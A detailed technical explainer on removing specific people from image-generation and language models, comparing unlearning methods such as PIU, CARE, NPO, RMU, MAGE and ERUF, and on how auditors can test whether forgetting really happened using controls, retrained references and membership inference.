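Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues faced a similar problem with Arc2Face, which draws a portrait from a face embedding. ESD would steer the model's prediction for the target's embedding towards the prediction it makes without an embedding. Arc2Face still draws a generic face without one, and steering towards that face can alter unrelated features or ruin the picture. Their method, proximity-guided identity unlearning (PIU), instead steers towards another specific person, called the anchor.

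Write f for the frozen original model's noise prediction given the target's embedding, and a for its prediction given the anchor's. When the edited model receives the target's embedding, its prediction should match

a − η(f − a)

The forget loss is the average squared difference between the two. This is ESD's formula with the anchor in place of the empty prompt. In a trial on ten people, η = 0 was not enough, although in principle it would make the model draw the anchor. Similarity to the target fell only from 0.76 to 0.56, and a test that matched each new face to the closest known person gave much the same results as before. With η = 1, the setting the researchers used for their main results, similarity fell to 0.34.

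A preserve loss covers everybody else. For other people's embeddings, the edited model's prediction should equal the frozen model's, and the loss is again the average squared difference. Training minimises

forget loss + 10 × preserve loss

To cover more than the photos at hand, the training also uses random blends of the target's embeddings.

The anchor must be neither too close to the target nor too far from it. The researchers average each person's face embeddings and compare the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then pick an anchor at random from the people whose similarity to the target is between 0.19 and 0.21. If the anchor is too close, f and a are nearly equal and training changes almost nothing. At a similarity of 0.4 or more, the anchor can even be the target under another label. If the anchor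 is too far away, the model passes through regions with no realistic faces, and the quality of its images drops.

A trial on 20 people compared several anchor distances. At 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the remaining similarity to the target was 0.29, 0.39 and 0.46. The researchers chose 0.2 because it changed pictures of other people least, but a provider that cared only about removing the target would use 0.1.

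PIU changes 37 million weights, 4.29% of the total, in the cross-attention layers where the model's internal signals differ most from one person to another. Retraining all 900 million weights degraded the model's images of everyone, including the people it was meant to keep. Images of those people scored only 0.29 for similarity to their real faces, compared with 0.71 after the smaller edit.

In the main experiment, the researchers removed 50 people, each separately from the original Arc2Face. Average similarity to the removed person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while average similarity for other people fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. UCE, adapted to the same model, reduced similarity to the removed person only to 0.59.

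The new faces have a similarity of 0.31 to the target, while the anchor's is about 0.2, so they still resemble the target a little more than the anchor does. The recognition network that produced these scores also supplies Arc2Face's embeddings, and the researchers ran a second network, AdaFace, as a check.

More than 95% of the weights are unchanged, including most of those that turn an embedding into a face. In principle, an embedding of the removed person that falls outside the blended region, perhaps from a childhood photo, could still produce her face. The anchor is also a real person from the photo collection, who may not want their face to appear when someone uploads a picture of a stranger.

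### Why erasing one face changes others

Faces share much of their structure, and a model stores that structure once, not separately for each person. An edit that removes everything the model uses to draw Bruce Lee would also remove much of what it uses to draw other people.

Without the preserve loss, the model in PIU's experiments also started to turn people it should have kept into the anchor. Their similarity to their own faces fell to 0.23, and their similarity to the anchor's face rose to 0.40. A preserve weight of 10 brought their similarity to their own faces back to 0.71, but doubling the weight to 20 raised the target's remaining similarity from 0.28 to 0.38.

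Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, try to separate the shared part from the personal part. Their method, CARE, works during generation. An earlier method, AdaVD, takes the value vectors that cross-attention produces from the prompt and subtracts whatever points in the target's direction. That direction includes ordinary face structure, so CARE corrects it using a small bank of other concepts that the model should keep, six by default:

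d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

Here t is the target's value vector, the rows of B are the value vectors of the M concepts in the bank, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how strongly those concepts are protected. The formula shrinks the parts of t that lie along directions the bank's concepts share, and the program subtracts along the resulting vector d instead of t.

The table shows the results of erasing Bruce Lee. The first column is a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so lower means stronger erasure. The other columns give the FID for four people the model should keep; a lower FID means their pictures changed less. SPM is another method that trains small add-on modules. Upman and colleagues took the older methods' figures from the AdaVD paper.

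| Method | Bruce Lee, match to prompt | Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.8 | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 25.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| SPM | 27.8 | 26.9 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 28.5 |
| AdaVD | 20.7 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| CARE | 18.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

MACE's figures look very poor here, but in Sun and colleagues' test the detector still recognised 97% of the other celebrities after MACE had erased ten. These results can both be true because FID measures any change in the pictures, including pose, background and lighting. A large value does not mean that Marilyn Monroe no longer looks like herself. The CLIP score has a similar weakness, since it measures how well a picture matches the words "Bruce Lee" and was not designed to identify faces.

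Low damage can also mean that the edit had little effect. With γ at 0.05, CARE barely changed images of Tom Cruise (an FID of 4.1), but Bruce Lee's match to the prompt was 30.0, almost the same as before the edit. Filling CARE's bank with concepts related to Bruce Lee also made it protect part of what it was supposed to remove, and the match rose from 17.2 to 22.9. PIU has the same problem when its anchor is too close to the target.

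CARE doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without CARE's extra code can generate Bruce Lee again. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds small adapters that switch on when the model's internal signals point towards the target. It also leaves the original weights frozen, so deleting the adapters restores the original model. Such edits can support a blocking claim for a service the provider runs itself, but not a recovery claim for weights that other people can download.

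The harm to other people is also uneven. Nguyen and colleagues found that faces similar to the removed one suffered most, while randomly chosen faces often changed little, even with GUIDE. An average over random celebrities can therefore show little damage even when the target's sister has become unrecognisable. An auditor should check people who share the target's first name or surname if the provider changed how the model processes a name, and the target's relatives and lookalikes if it changed how the model processes a face embedding.

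## How a person is removed from a language model

A provider can stop a chatbot from reciting facts about a person by changing the prompt that reaches the model, the decoding step that turns the model's scores into words, or the model's weights. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort unlearning methods into these three groups in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Only the third group can remove information from the weights, because the other two leave them unchanged.

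### Changing the prompt or the decoding

A prompt method changes the user's question before the model receives it. It might add an instruction not to discuss the target person, garble any question that mentions her, or precede the question with examples that steer the model away from the answer.

A decoding method alters the logits after the model has computed them. One such method, ULD (Unlearning from Logit Difference), trains a second model to remember the forget set and picks each token from

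z_original − κ·z_second

where κ sets the strength. Suppose that after "Jackie Chan was born in" the original model gives "Hong" a logit of 9 and "Beijing" 5, while the second model gives them 8 and 1. With κ = 0.75 the results are 3 and 4.25, so "Beijing" wins. The original model still scores "Hong" as highly as ever, and the provider now also has a second model trained specifically to remember Chan.

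An auditor who holds the weights can undo either kind of change by leaving out the added text or using ordinary decoding. Hu and colleagues conclude that these methods don't satisfy the GDPR's right to erasure, but that legal question is currently unsettled. Like CARE and GRACE, these methods can support a blocking claim but not a recovery claim.

### Training the true answer away

Most weight methods train the model further, to minimise

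forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set, or better at refusing to do so. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at everything else. λ sets the balance between the two losses. Xu and colleagues give a similar formula with an optional third term that penalises moving too far from the original weights.

In the table, p is the probability that the model gives the true answer to a question about the target person, and p₀ is the same probability in the original model. Ordinary training minimises −log p. The table shows what five unlearning methods minimise instead. The last column gives replies from a test in which Hu and colleagues taught a model details about 400 fictitious people, then made it unlearn some of them. Emma Harris, one of the fictitious people, was born in 1980.

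| Method | Forget loss | Retain loss | Reply about Emma Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | None | A string of 5s |
| Gradient difference | log p | Ordinary training loss | A string of 2s |
| Gradient ascent with KL | log p | Distance from the original model's predictions | A string of 2s |
| Preference optimisation | −log of the probability of "I don't know" | Ordinary training loss | An apology for not knowing |
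| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) | Either of the above | 1981 |

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign of the loss reversed. It drives p, the probability the model assigns to the answer being forgotten, towards zero. Because log p has no lower limit, the training has no natural end. For a one-token answer, the slope of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.999 when p is 0.001. Training therefore pushes weakly while the model is still likely to give the answer, and hardest once it no longer is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that forgetting under gradient ascent improved briefly and then collapsed, along with the model's general abilities. Stopping early helps, but they could find no pattern in when to stop.

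Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. The KL version instead keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This constraint is tighter because it covers the probability of every possible next token, not just the correct one. Neither addition changes the forget loss, so p still falls toward zero.

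A model that had never encountered Emma Harris would still give 1980 a modest probability as her birth year, so unlearning should not reduce that probability to zero. Hu and colleagues scored forgetting of birth years by the average error, counting 20 years or more as 100%. NPO scored 55%, while gradient ascent and its two variants scored markedly higher, often exceeding 80% across the details tested. But all the birth years lay between 1975 and 2005, and a blind guess in that range would score about 49%. NPO's score was therefore the closest to that of a model with no information about the person. Making the true answer extremely unlikely can also reveal it, because an auditor can look for it among the least likely candidates.

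Preference optimisation raises the probability of a refusal, and the probability of the true answer falls only because probabilities must add up to one. If refusals take 0.98, all other responses share the remaining 0.02, and nothing in the forget loss stops the true answer from taking most of that, so the method is close to suppression by design. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that models trained to refuse tend to say "I don't know" to commonsense questions.

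NPO adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the worse ones, which here are the true answers to be forgotten. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so this weight is 1 and NPO's update is the same size as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, the weight drops to about 0.02 when p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, and training on that fact nearly stops. With β = 0.1, the weight at that point is still 0.77, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. A provider that reports using NPO should therefore also report β.

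Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under negative preference optimization (NPO). They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that came statistically close to a model retrained without them while keeping most of its abilities. Increasing the weight on the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while NPO changed the content.

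Still, NPO's loss compares p with p₀, the probability before unlearning. The final value of p depends on β, the retain loss and the length of training, and none of these is set using the output of a model that was never trained on data about the person.

### Disturbing the activations

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) calculates its loss from the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, rather than from the answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a paper about hazardous knowledge, introduced the method. An early version steered activations from those of an "expert" towards those of a "novice"; RMU steers them in a random direction instead.

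Let h be the activation for one token at a chosen layer, h₀ the activation for the same token in the original model, u a random direction, and c a number that sets its size. RMU minimises

average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

The later layers then receive much the same meaningless input for any text about the target, so the true answer's probability should drop towards that of a guess. The random direction has to stay fixed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a method similar to RMU on multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with a fixed direction, but the model forgot very little when the direction changed at every step, because the pushes cancelled out.

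*REVS* (2024) adapted RMU to personal data as a baseline. On one model, the best value of c was 1 for social security numbers and 1,000 for email addresses, so an auditor needs to know the settings as well as the method. RMU now serves mostly as a baseline for newer methods, and one in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) outperforms it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU mainly changes the strongest directions in the activations, and that further training easily reverses such changes.

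### Why a person is harder than a document

To remove a document, a provider can use its text as the forget set, but there is no equivalent file for a person. A model's information about Jackie Chan, for example, comes from reviews, interviews, fan pages and articles about other actors.

Many of these facts are also about other people or things. Chan's role in *Rush Hour*, for example, is also a fact about the film and about his co-star, Chris Tucker. If the retain set includes an article on Tucker, the model is trained to remember and forget the same fact. A private individual shares such facts with relatives, employers and places. A model that no longer gives a woman's address when asked about her may still give it when asked where her husband lives.

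Isolated details are easier to remove. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another's, so removing one should disturb the rest of the model less.

If the person supplies the forget set herself, she has to send the provider the information she wants removed, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Anchors to Supervision*. A malicious requester could also include other people's data, or plant text that makes the forgetting reversible.

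### Drawing the forget set from the model

Li and colleagues propose corpus-free unlearning, in which the requester supplies only a name and perhaps a one-line description. Their system, MAGE, builds the forget set by questioning the model:

1. It asks about the target ten times and keeps the people, works and places that come up in at least two of the ten replies.
2. It asks about the target again in connection with each of these, which produces a network of associations.
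3. It follows random paths through the network, favouring the strongest links, and has the model turn each link into a question with the target as its answer. For Taylor Swift, one question asks which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014.
4. It writes similar questions about her neighbours in the network, such as Ed Sheeran, for the model to keep answering.

The provider then runs any of the usual training methods on these questions. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat trained with NPO, averaged over eight famous people. The first two columns measure how much of the correct answer the model still produced. ELUDe and RWKU build their questions from Wikipedia with the help of a stronger model. DirectQA prompts the model for questions and answers about the target.

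| Source of the forget set | Facts about the target | Facts about neighbours | General knowledge quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| RWKU | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| ELUDe | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| DirectQA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| MAGE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

MAGE removed the most information about the target without outside data, but it also did the most damage to the neighbours, and the quiz score fell by more than half. Li and colleagues say that MAGE preserves overall utility, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. MAGE did less damage with gradient ascent, but also removed less.

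In another experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 mark each of MAGE's questions as factually correct or incorrect, then varied the share of correct ones in the forget set from 0 to 100%. The results barely changed. The researchers suggest that matching the model's own patterns of memory matters more than accuracy. Another explanation is that every answer in the forget set is the target's name, so training may mostly teach the model not to say the name, whatever the facts. An auditor should therefore also give the model the name and ask for the facts.

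MAGE can also miss information that the model stores but rarely generates unprompted. For one invented author, it recovered the birthplace, year of birth, genre, awards and books, but not the author's gender or the parents' occupations, though direct questions did reveal the occupations. If someone is worried about one obscure fact, such as an old address, MAGE could miss that fact. A provider also cannot reuse the forget set on its next model, because different models store different information about the same person.

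### Erasing an activation signature

ERUF, the method in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, is meant to weaken the model's internal response to the target person. It runs prompts about her and about other people through the model, then subtracts the average activation for the others from the average for her to get a direction called her signature. A small add-on, the capsule, then shrinks only the part of each activation that lies along the signature, and only when that part is unusually large.

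A capsule is extra code that anyone could delete, so ERUF finally trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce its effect. Training favours the answers the model gave with the capsule over its original factual ones. It also penalises the original answers and any probability the model assigns to the words of her name. An auditor should check that the provider merged the adapter into the weights, because a separate adapter is as easy to delete as GRACE's.

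The researchers judge the result by two measurements. One is the share of replies that contain the target's name. The other is the probability the model places on words associated with her during the first ten tokens of a reply, divided by the same figure before unlearning. They define three outcomes:

- Type I, attenuation: at most 5% of replies name her, and the ratio is below 1.
- Type II, obfuscation: at most 5% of replies name her, but the ratio is above 1.
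- Type III, instability: more than 5% of replies name her.

| Model | Replies naming the target | Probability ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 | Type I |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 | Type I |
| Llama 3B | 0% | 3.1 | Type II |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.0 | Type II |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.4 | Type III |

After unlearning, Llama 3B never named the targets, so it would have passed a test that checked only its replies. But it placed three times as much probability on words associated with them as it had before unlearning. The bar for Type I is still low, because a model would pass if this probability fell to 0.9 times its earlier value, and the comparison is not with a retrained reference.

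The more persuasive results come from probes that avoid the person's usual name. The researchers questioned Llama 8B using nicknames, descriptions, relationship clues, blanked-out names and other languages, along with some direct questions. ERUF lowered the recovery rate, the share of probes that elicited knowledge of the person, from 64% to 20%. The rate fell from 79% to 16% for relationship clues, but only from 70% to 34% for prompts that pressed the model to answer. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, had a recovery rate of 75%, higher than the untouched model's, though nobody had tuned it to resist such probes. The 20% figure is hard to judge because the comparison includes no model that had never learned about these people. ERUF also suppressed related musicians it had not been asked to forget.

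### When a photograph leads to the same facts

Many chatbots now read images as well as text, so a user can ask for a man's salary by giving his name or by uploading his photograph. If a provider trains away the answers to only one of these kinds of question, the model may still answer the other. The model should still be able to describe the man's hair colour from the photograph, since that takes no memory of who he is.

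Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, built a test of this from 1,000 invented people, each with a computer-generated face and made-up personal details. They trained two image-reading models on the profiles and then tried to remove some of them. Their own method, SMFA (Sculpted Memory Forgetting Adapter), works in three steps:

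1. Train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the people to forget, and record the change in each weight, F.
2. Train the original model separately on a few of the people to keep, and record the change in each weight, A.
3. Cancel F wherever it has the opposite sign to A and is much larger, and add what is left of F to the original weights.

"Much larger" means |F| > kρ|A|, where ρ corrects for the overall sizes of the two updates and k was 5 in the main tests. The table gives the results for the model LLaVA-OneVision when 5% of the people were to be removed. Another language model scored the factual accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10.

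| Model | To forget, asked with a photo | To forget, asked in text | To keep, asked with a photo | To keep, asked in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the profiles | 1.46 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Trained on the profiles | 7.48 | 8.68 | 7.69 | 8.91 |
| Existing refusal method (IDK Tuning) | 4.77 | 5.72 | 6.03 | 8.44 |
| SMFA | 4.73 | 5.64 | 6.56 | 8.42 |

In the top row, SMFA closed 46% of the gap between the trained model and the one that had never seen the profiles when the question came with a photograph, and only 39% when it came as text. These results don't support Zeng and colleagues' claim that SMFA effectively erases the targeted knowledge. When the question came with a photograph, SMFA did preserve the model's knowledge of the people it was meant to keep somewhat better than the existing method did.

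Much of the shortfall comes from the third step. On a separate measure of word overlap with the true answers, refusal training alone lowered the score on photo questions to 0.31, close to the 0.24 of the model that never saw the profiles. Cancelling the conflicting changes raised the score to 0.46, but it also helped the model retain information about the people it was meant to remember.

Zenglin Shi, who led the work, gave a more cautious account than the paper does. Shi told 王 (2026), in the Chinese news report *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, that questioning can still bring out some of the targeted data. The team plans to test the method next on public information about real people, such as celebrities. Models learn about celebrities from scattered sources over a long training run, whereas the models in this work were trained on neat question-and-answer pairs about invented people shortly before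 the method was applied.

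## Baselines, controls and ordinary tests

The advantage of testing with invented people is that researchers know exactly what the model learned about them and when. With a real person, the auditor has to find that out by testing the unaltered model.

### Proving that the model knew the person

The 2024 benchmark RWKU targets 200 famous people because most language models have learned something about them. Fame is only a rough guide to what a particular model has learned, so Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) added a check in *PRMU*, a benchmark for models that process images as well as text. They picked public figures from a popularity ranking, about a third of them fairly obscure, and used GPT-5.4 to write questions from each person's Wikipedia and Wikidata entries. They kept a question only if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered it correctly, and dropped anyone left with too few questions.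 That left 1,080 people, with about 50,600 text questions and 41,300 questions with a picture.

The same model filtered the questions for every model tested. One of those, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored only 0.61 on open questions before any unlearning. A reply scores 1 if it contains all the words of the correct answer in order. Some of the shortfall is due to phrasing, but the smaller model presumably also lacks some facts that the larger one has, and failing to produce those after unlearning isn't forgetting.

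Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, question the model before altering it. They ask what each person or thing is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A second language model marks each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and the study includes only targets that score at least 0.5 on all three questions. This threshold is low, because "a person" is a partly correct answer to the category question about anybody. An auditor could ask the same questions about a made-up name and discard any question the model answers just as well for that name.

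If the unaltered model answers questions about a private individual no more accurately than guessing would, the test ends there, and the auditor can report only that there was no sign the model contained information about her.

### Recognising a face

For celebrities, researchers usually rely on the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source classifier that compares a face with a fixed list of famous people and returns the most likely name. Lu and colleagues used it to test MACE. They chose 200 celebrities whom the detector identified correctly in more than 99% of portraits generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4, then erased 100 of them and kept the other 100. This excluded anyone the model draws badly or the detector can't identify, so the results may not carry over to less famous people.

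A private individual is not on the detector's list, so the auditor has to compute a face embedding for each generated portrait, compare it with embeddings of the target's real photographs, and count a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold. The auditor can set the threshold by first running the system on real photographs. A good threshold accepts most pairs of photographs of the target and rejects nearly all pairs that show the target and somebody else, including relatives.

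Both kinds of identity detector make false matches. The celebrity detector always returns the closest match on its list, so even a portrait of nobody in particular gets a celebrity's name, occasionally the target's. With embeddings, false matches add up over many comparisons. If the threshold accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000, an auditor who generates 3,000 portraits should expect about three to match a woman the model has never seen. Comparing each portrait with ten photographs of her and keeping the best score could produce up to ten times as many false matches.

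Even one in 1,000 may be too optimistic, because that rate applies to random strangers. If the prompt asks for a woman of sixty with short grey hair, every portrait will share those features with the target, and face-recognition systems confuse people of the same age, sex and ethnicity more often. The PIU and SUGAR experiments reported average similarity, but the average can be 0.3 even when a few portraits are unmistakably of her.

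### Positive and negative controls

A positive control runs the same probe where it should succeed, usually on the unaltered model. If the probe fails there too, the prompt or the detector is at fault, and a failure on the changed model isn't evidence of forgetting. In the MACE test, the detector recognised 96.5% of the unaltered model's portraits of the people due for erasure, so the probe worked.

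A negative control runs the same probe on a model that was never trained on the target, to show how often the probe produces a likeness by itself. Suppose a probe produces a woman's likeness in 6% of attempts on the changed model. If the negative control gives 5%, there is hardly any evidence that the changed model retains her likeness. If it gives 0.1%, the changed model produces her likeness sixty times as often as the control model. A negative control has already shown that one probe for image models was misleading.

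The best negative control is the retrained reference, but according to Lu and colleagues, retraining Stable Diffusion takes over 150,000 hours on an A100 GPU. A more practical substitute is a similar model whose training data ended before the target became known, though it will differ in other ways too. The weakest option is to enter a made-up name into the unaltered model and count how many of the resulting faces match the target. This measures the detector's false-match rate for that kind of prompt, but not how many false matches a more elaborate probe might add.

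An auditor should also test whether the model still knows people the provider meant to keep. Chen and colleagues matched each target with five "neighbours" of similar occupation, nationality, birth year, fame and appearance. The table shows the results of removing 150 people at once from Qwen3-VL-8B. SGPE, their own method, applies an edit only when the input seems to concern a target.

| Method | Targets, multiple choice | Targets, open questions | Neighbours, open questions | Unrelated people, open questions |
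|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SGPE | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Gradient ascent lowered the targets' score on open questions by almost a quarter, but it lowered everyone else's nearly as much. The model had become worse at answering questions about people in general, so the drop does not show that it partly forgot the targets. SGPE affected the targets more than the others, but the model still picked the right answer from a list as often as before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scores of this kind mainly measure suppression.

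An audit that checks for damage only in people who resemble the target can miss some of it. Li, Zhu and colleagues had a model unlearn entities whose internal activations overlapped with those of other entities, whether or not they were obviously related. The model's knowledge of the other entities, which it was meant to keep, fell by an average of 0.33 on their scale from 0 to 1. It fell by only 0.05 when they removed the same number of randomly chosen entities. An auditor with access to the model's weights can look for such overlaps, and one without access should at least include some randomly chosen people among the controls.

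### One score for erasing and keeping

Lu and colleagues combine the two halves of the celebrity test in a harmonic mean. Write E for the share of portraits in which the detector still recognises an erased person, and K for the share in which it recognises a retained person:

score = 2 / (1/(1 − E) + 1/K)

When MACE erased 100 people, E was 4.31% and K was 84.56%, so the score was 2 / (1/0.9569 + 1/0.8456) = 0.898. The unaltered model scores only 0.068, because it still draws nearly everyone who was meant to be erased. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a method that erases nobody scores low even if it preserves everyone else.

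Models that fail in opposite ways can get almost the same combined score. Lu and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of MACE. One still drew recognisable portraits of erased people 68% of the time and of other people 85% of the time, and scored 0.467. Another cut those rates to 0.08% and 32%, and scored 0.487. A provider that reports only this score doesn't show whether the model can still draw a recognisable portrait of the target person.

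E is also an average over 100 people. A value of 4.3% could come from a model that draws each person about once in 23 attempts, or from one that almost never draws 96 of them but draws the other four almost every time. Testing whether a model has forgotten a specific person therefore requires the rate for that person's name.

Results for the same method vary widely between papers. *Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after UCE had erased 100 celebrities, the detector recognised 0.12% of their portraits. *UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 20%, and Sun and colleagues found 59%. The three groups probably chose different settings, especially for how strongly UCE protects other prompts. The UnHype method, a network that generates a small add-on to the weights for each prompt, had recognition rates of 0.46% for erased people and 86% for retained ones,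 both better than MACE's. An auditor should test the provider's own model, because its result may be far from the published figure for the method.

### Models that pass because they are broken

A model that can no longer draw anything will not draw the target. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, erased ten kinds of object from SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion v1.4. An image classifier recognised the objects in 87% of the original model's pictures, but in none of the pictures made after erasure with UCE or RECE. RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit against text vectors that revive the concept.

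Those would be the best results in the study if the models still worked properly. The FID on everyday prompts (lower is better) rose from 12 to 37 with UCE and 36 with RECE, and the pictures matched their prompts much less closely. Deng and colleagues treat both models as unusable. With the other existing methods, the classifier still recognised the objects in 64 to 78% of pictures.

AVCE, the method Deng and colleagues propose, reduced recognition to 8% with an FID of 15. It edits the self-attention layers, which connect different parts of a picture, as well as the cross-attention layers, which process the prompt. AVCE also scored much better than its rivals in an audit that gives the model a partly noised picture of the object and checks whether the model restores it. But Deng and colleagues used a signal from this kind of audit while training AVCE, so its score is less impressive than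 a good score on an unfamiliar test would be. None of the experiments involved people.

The celebrity test in *Set You Straight*, where Li, Lu and colleagues propose the ANT method, shows the same problem with faces. The fourth column gives the share of pictures with a clearly recognisable face, whoever it belongs to.

| Method | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | Pictures with a clear face | FID on everyday prompts |
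|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96.5% | 93.9% | 98.8% | 14.0 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.9% | 71.8% | 106.6 |
| RECE | 2.4% | 23.7% | – | 177.6 |
| ESD-u | 4.1% | 39.1% | 47.2% | 15.1 |
| MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% | 98.2% | 12.8 |
| ANT | 4.3% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 11.7 |

ESD-u, MACE and ANT appear equally good at erasing people, but more than half of ESD-u's images contain no clear face, so the detector often had no face to identify. The FID doesn't show this problem because it is calculated on images generated from everyday captions, which ESD-u still produces well. An auditor therefore needs to count how many images contain a clear face as well as how many match the person.

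A language model can also pass a forgetting test by producing nonsense. One model answered a question about Emma Harris with a string of 5s, which didn't reveal her year of birth. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) therefore uses a judge model to mark each reply separately for relevance to the question and for correctness. The aim is a fluent answer that scores high on relevance and low on correctness because it doesn't contain the fact. The correctness mark gives credit for any matching fact, such as the right city or profession, even if the model guessed it, so the test still needs a negative control.

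### Comparing answers with a retrained reference

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors on which Zhang and colleagues tested NPO, comes with a real retrained reference. Maini, Feng and colleagues, who published it in 2024, wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. One model trains on all of them, and the reference trains on all except the authors in the forget set. For each question about a forgotten author, a program then computes

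truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the fact might score 0.1. One that doesn't should usually score somewhere near 1.

This gives one list of ratios for the unlearned model and another for the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two lists. Let F(x) be the share of a model's ratios that are no higher than x. The test finds the largest gap between the two models at any x:

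D = max |F_unlearned(x) − F_reference(x)|

The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 usually counts as a pass.

A high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference, which is easy to achieve with few questions. A forget set of 20 authors has 400 questions, and a gap of about 0.10 is enough for the model to fail. For one person with 20 questions, the gap must be about 0.45. If the model still clearly favours the truth on eight of the person's 20 facts and the reference favours it on none, the gap is 0.40, the p-value is about 0.08, and the model passes. The test also pools the ratios, ignoring which question each belongs to. An auditor should also look at the individual facts, especially any that the person is worried about.

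Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *FAME* to 1,000 invented actors and film directors in five languages, with 20 facts about each. They kept some of these people out of all training, so the model had certainly never learned about them. The table gives their results for a small Llama model that had to forget everything about certain people. The first three columns measure how closely its answers match the correct wording, from 0 to 100. The last measures how well a test can detect from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a record, where 0.5 is chance level.

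| Model | Forgotten people | People to keep | People never used | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone in the first two groups | 79.5 | 80.5 | 29.0 | 0.94 |
| Retrained reference | 29.2 | 86.3 | 28.6 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 0.56 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 38.1 | 75.2 | 28.5 | 0.84 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.1 | 92.3 | 19.7 | 0.91 |

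The reference model scores 29 on people who were not in its training data, partly because a correct answer repeats words from the question. So 29 is the right score for a forgotten person, and the "I don't know" model's 0.1 is much too low. Its refusals reveal exactly which people it was meant to forget. Gradient ascent scores close to the reference in the first and last columns, but it also removes most of the model's knowledge of everyone else.

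In one example from Savelli and colleagues, an invented person named Monica Hughes was born on 21 March 1987. The reference model gave her birth date as 26 July 1984, and the model unlearned with gradient ascent and KL gave 18 January 1987. The researchers count the second answer as successful forgetting because the full date is wrong, even though the year is right. One correct year could be a coincidence, but an exact-match score would miss the pattern even if every answer had the right year.

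### Membership inference

The last column of that table comes from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the record, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. If the loss is below a threshold, the test classifies the record as training data. After successful unlearning, test results for the forgotten records should resemble those for records the model never trained on.

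A test that applies the same loss threshold to every record is weak, because some text is predictable to any model. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the test is run on two sentences about the target. The first is a stock phrase, with a loss of 1.0 in a model that trained on it and 1.4 in one that didn't. The second contains an unusual address, with losses of 3.0 and 5.0. The test labels the first sentence "trained on" and the second "not trained on" for both models. Its score over many such sentences will be near 0.5, and a provider could present that as proof that the records are gone.

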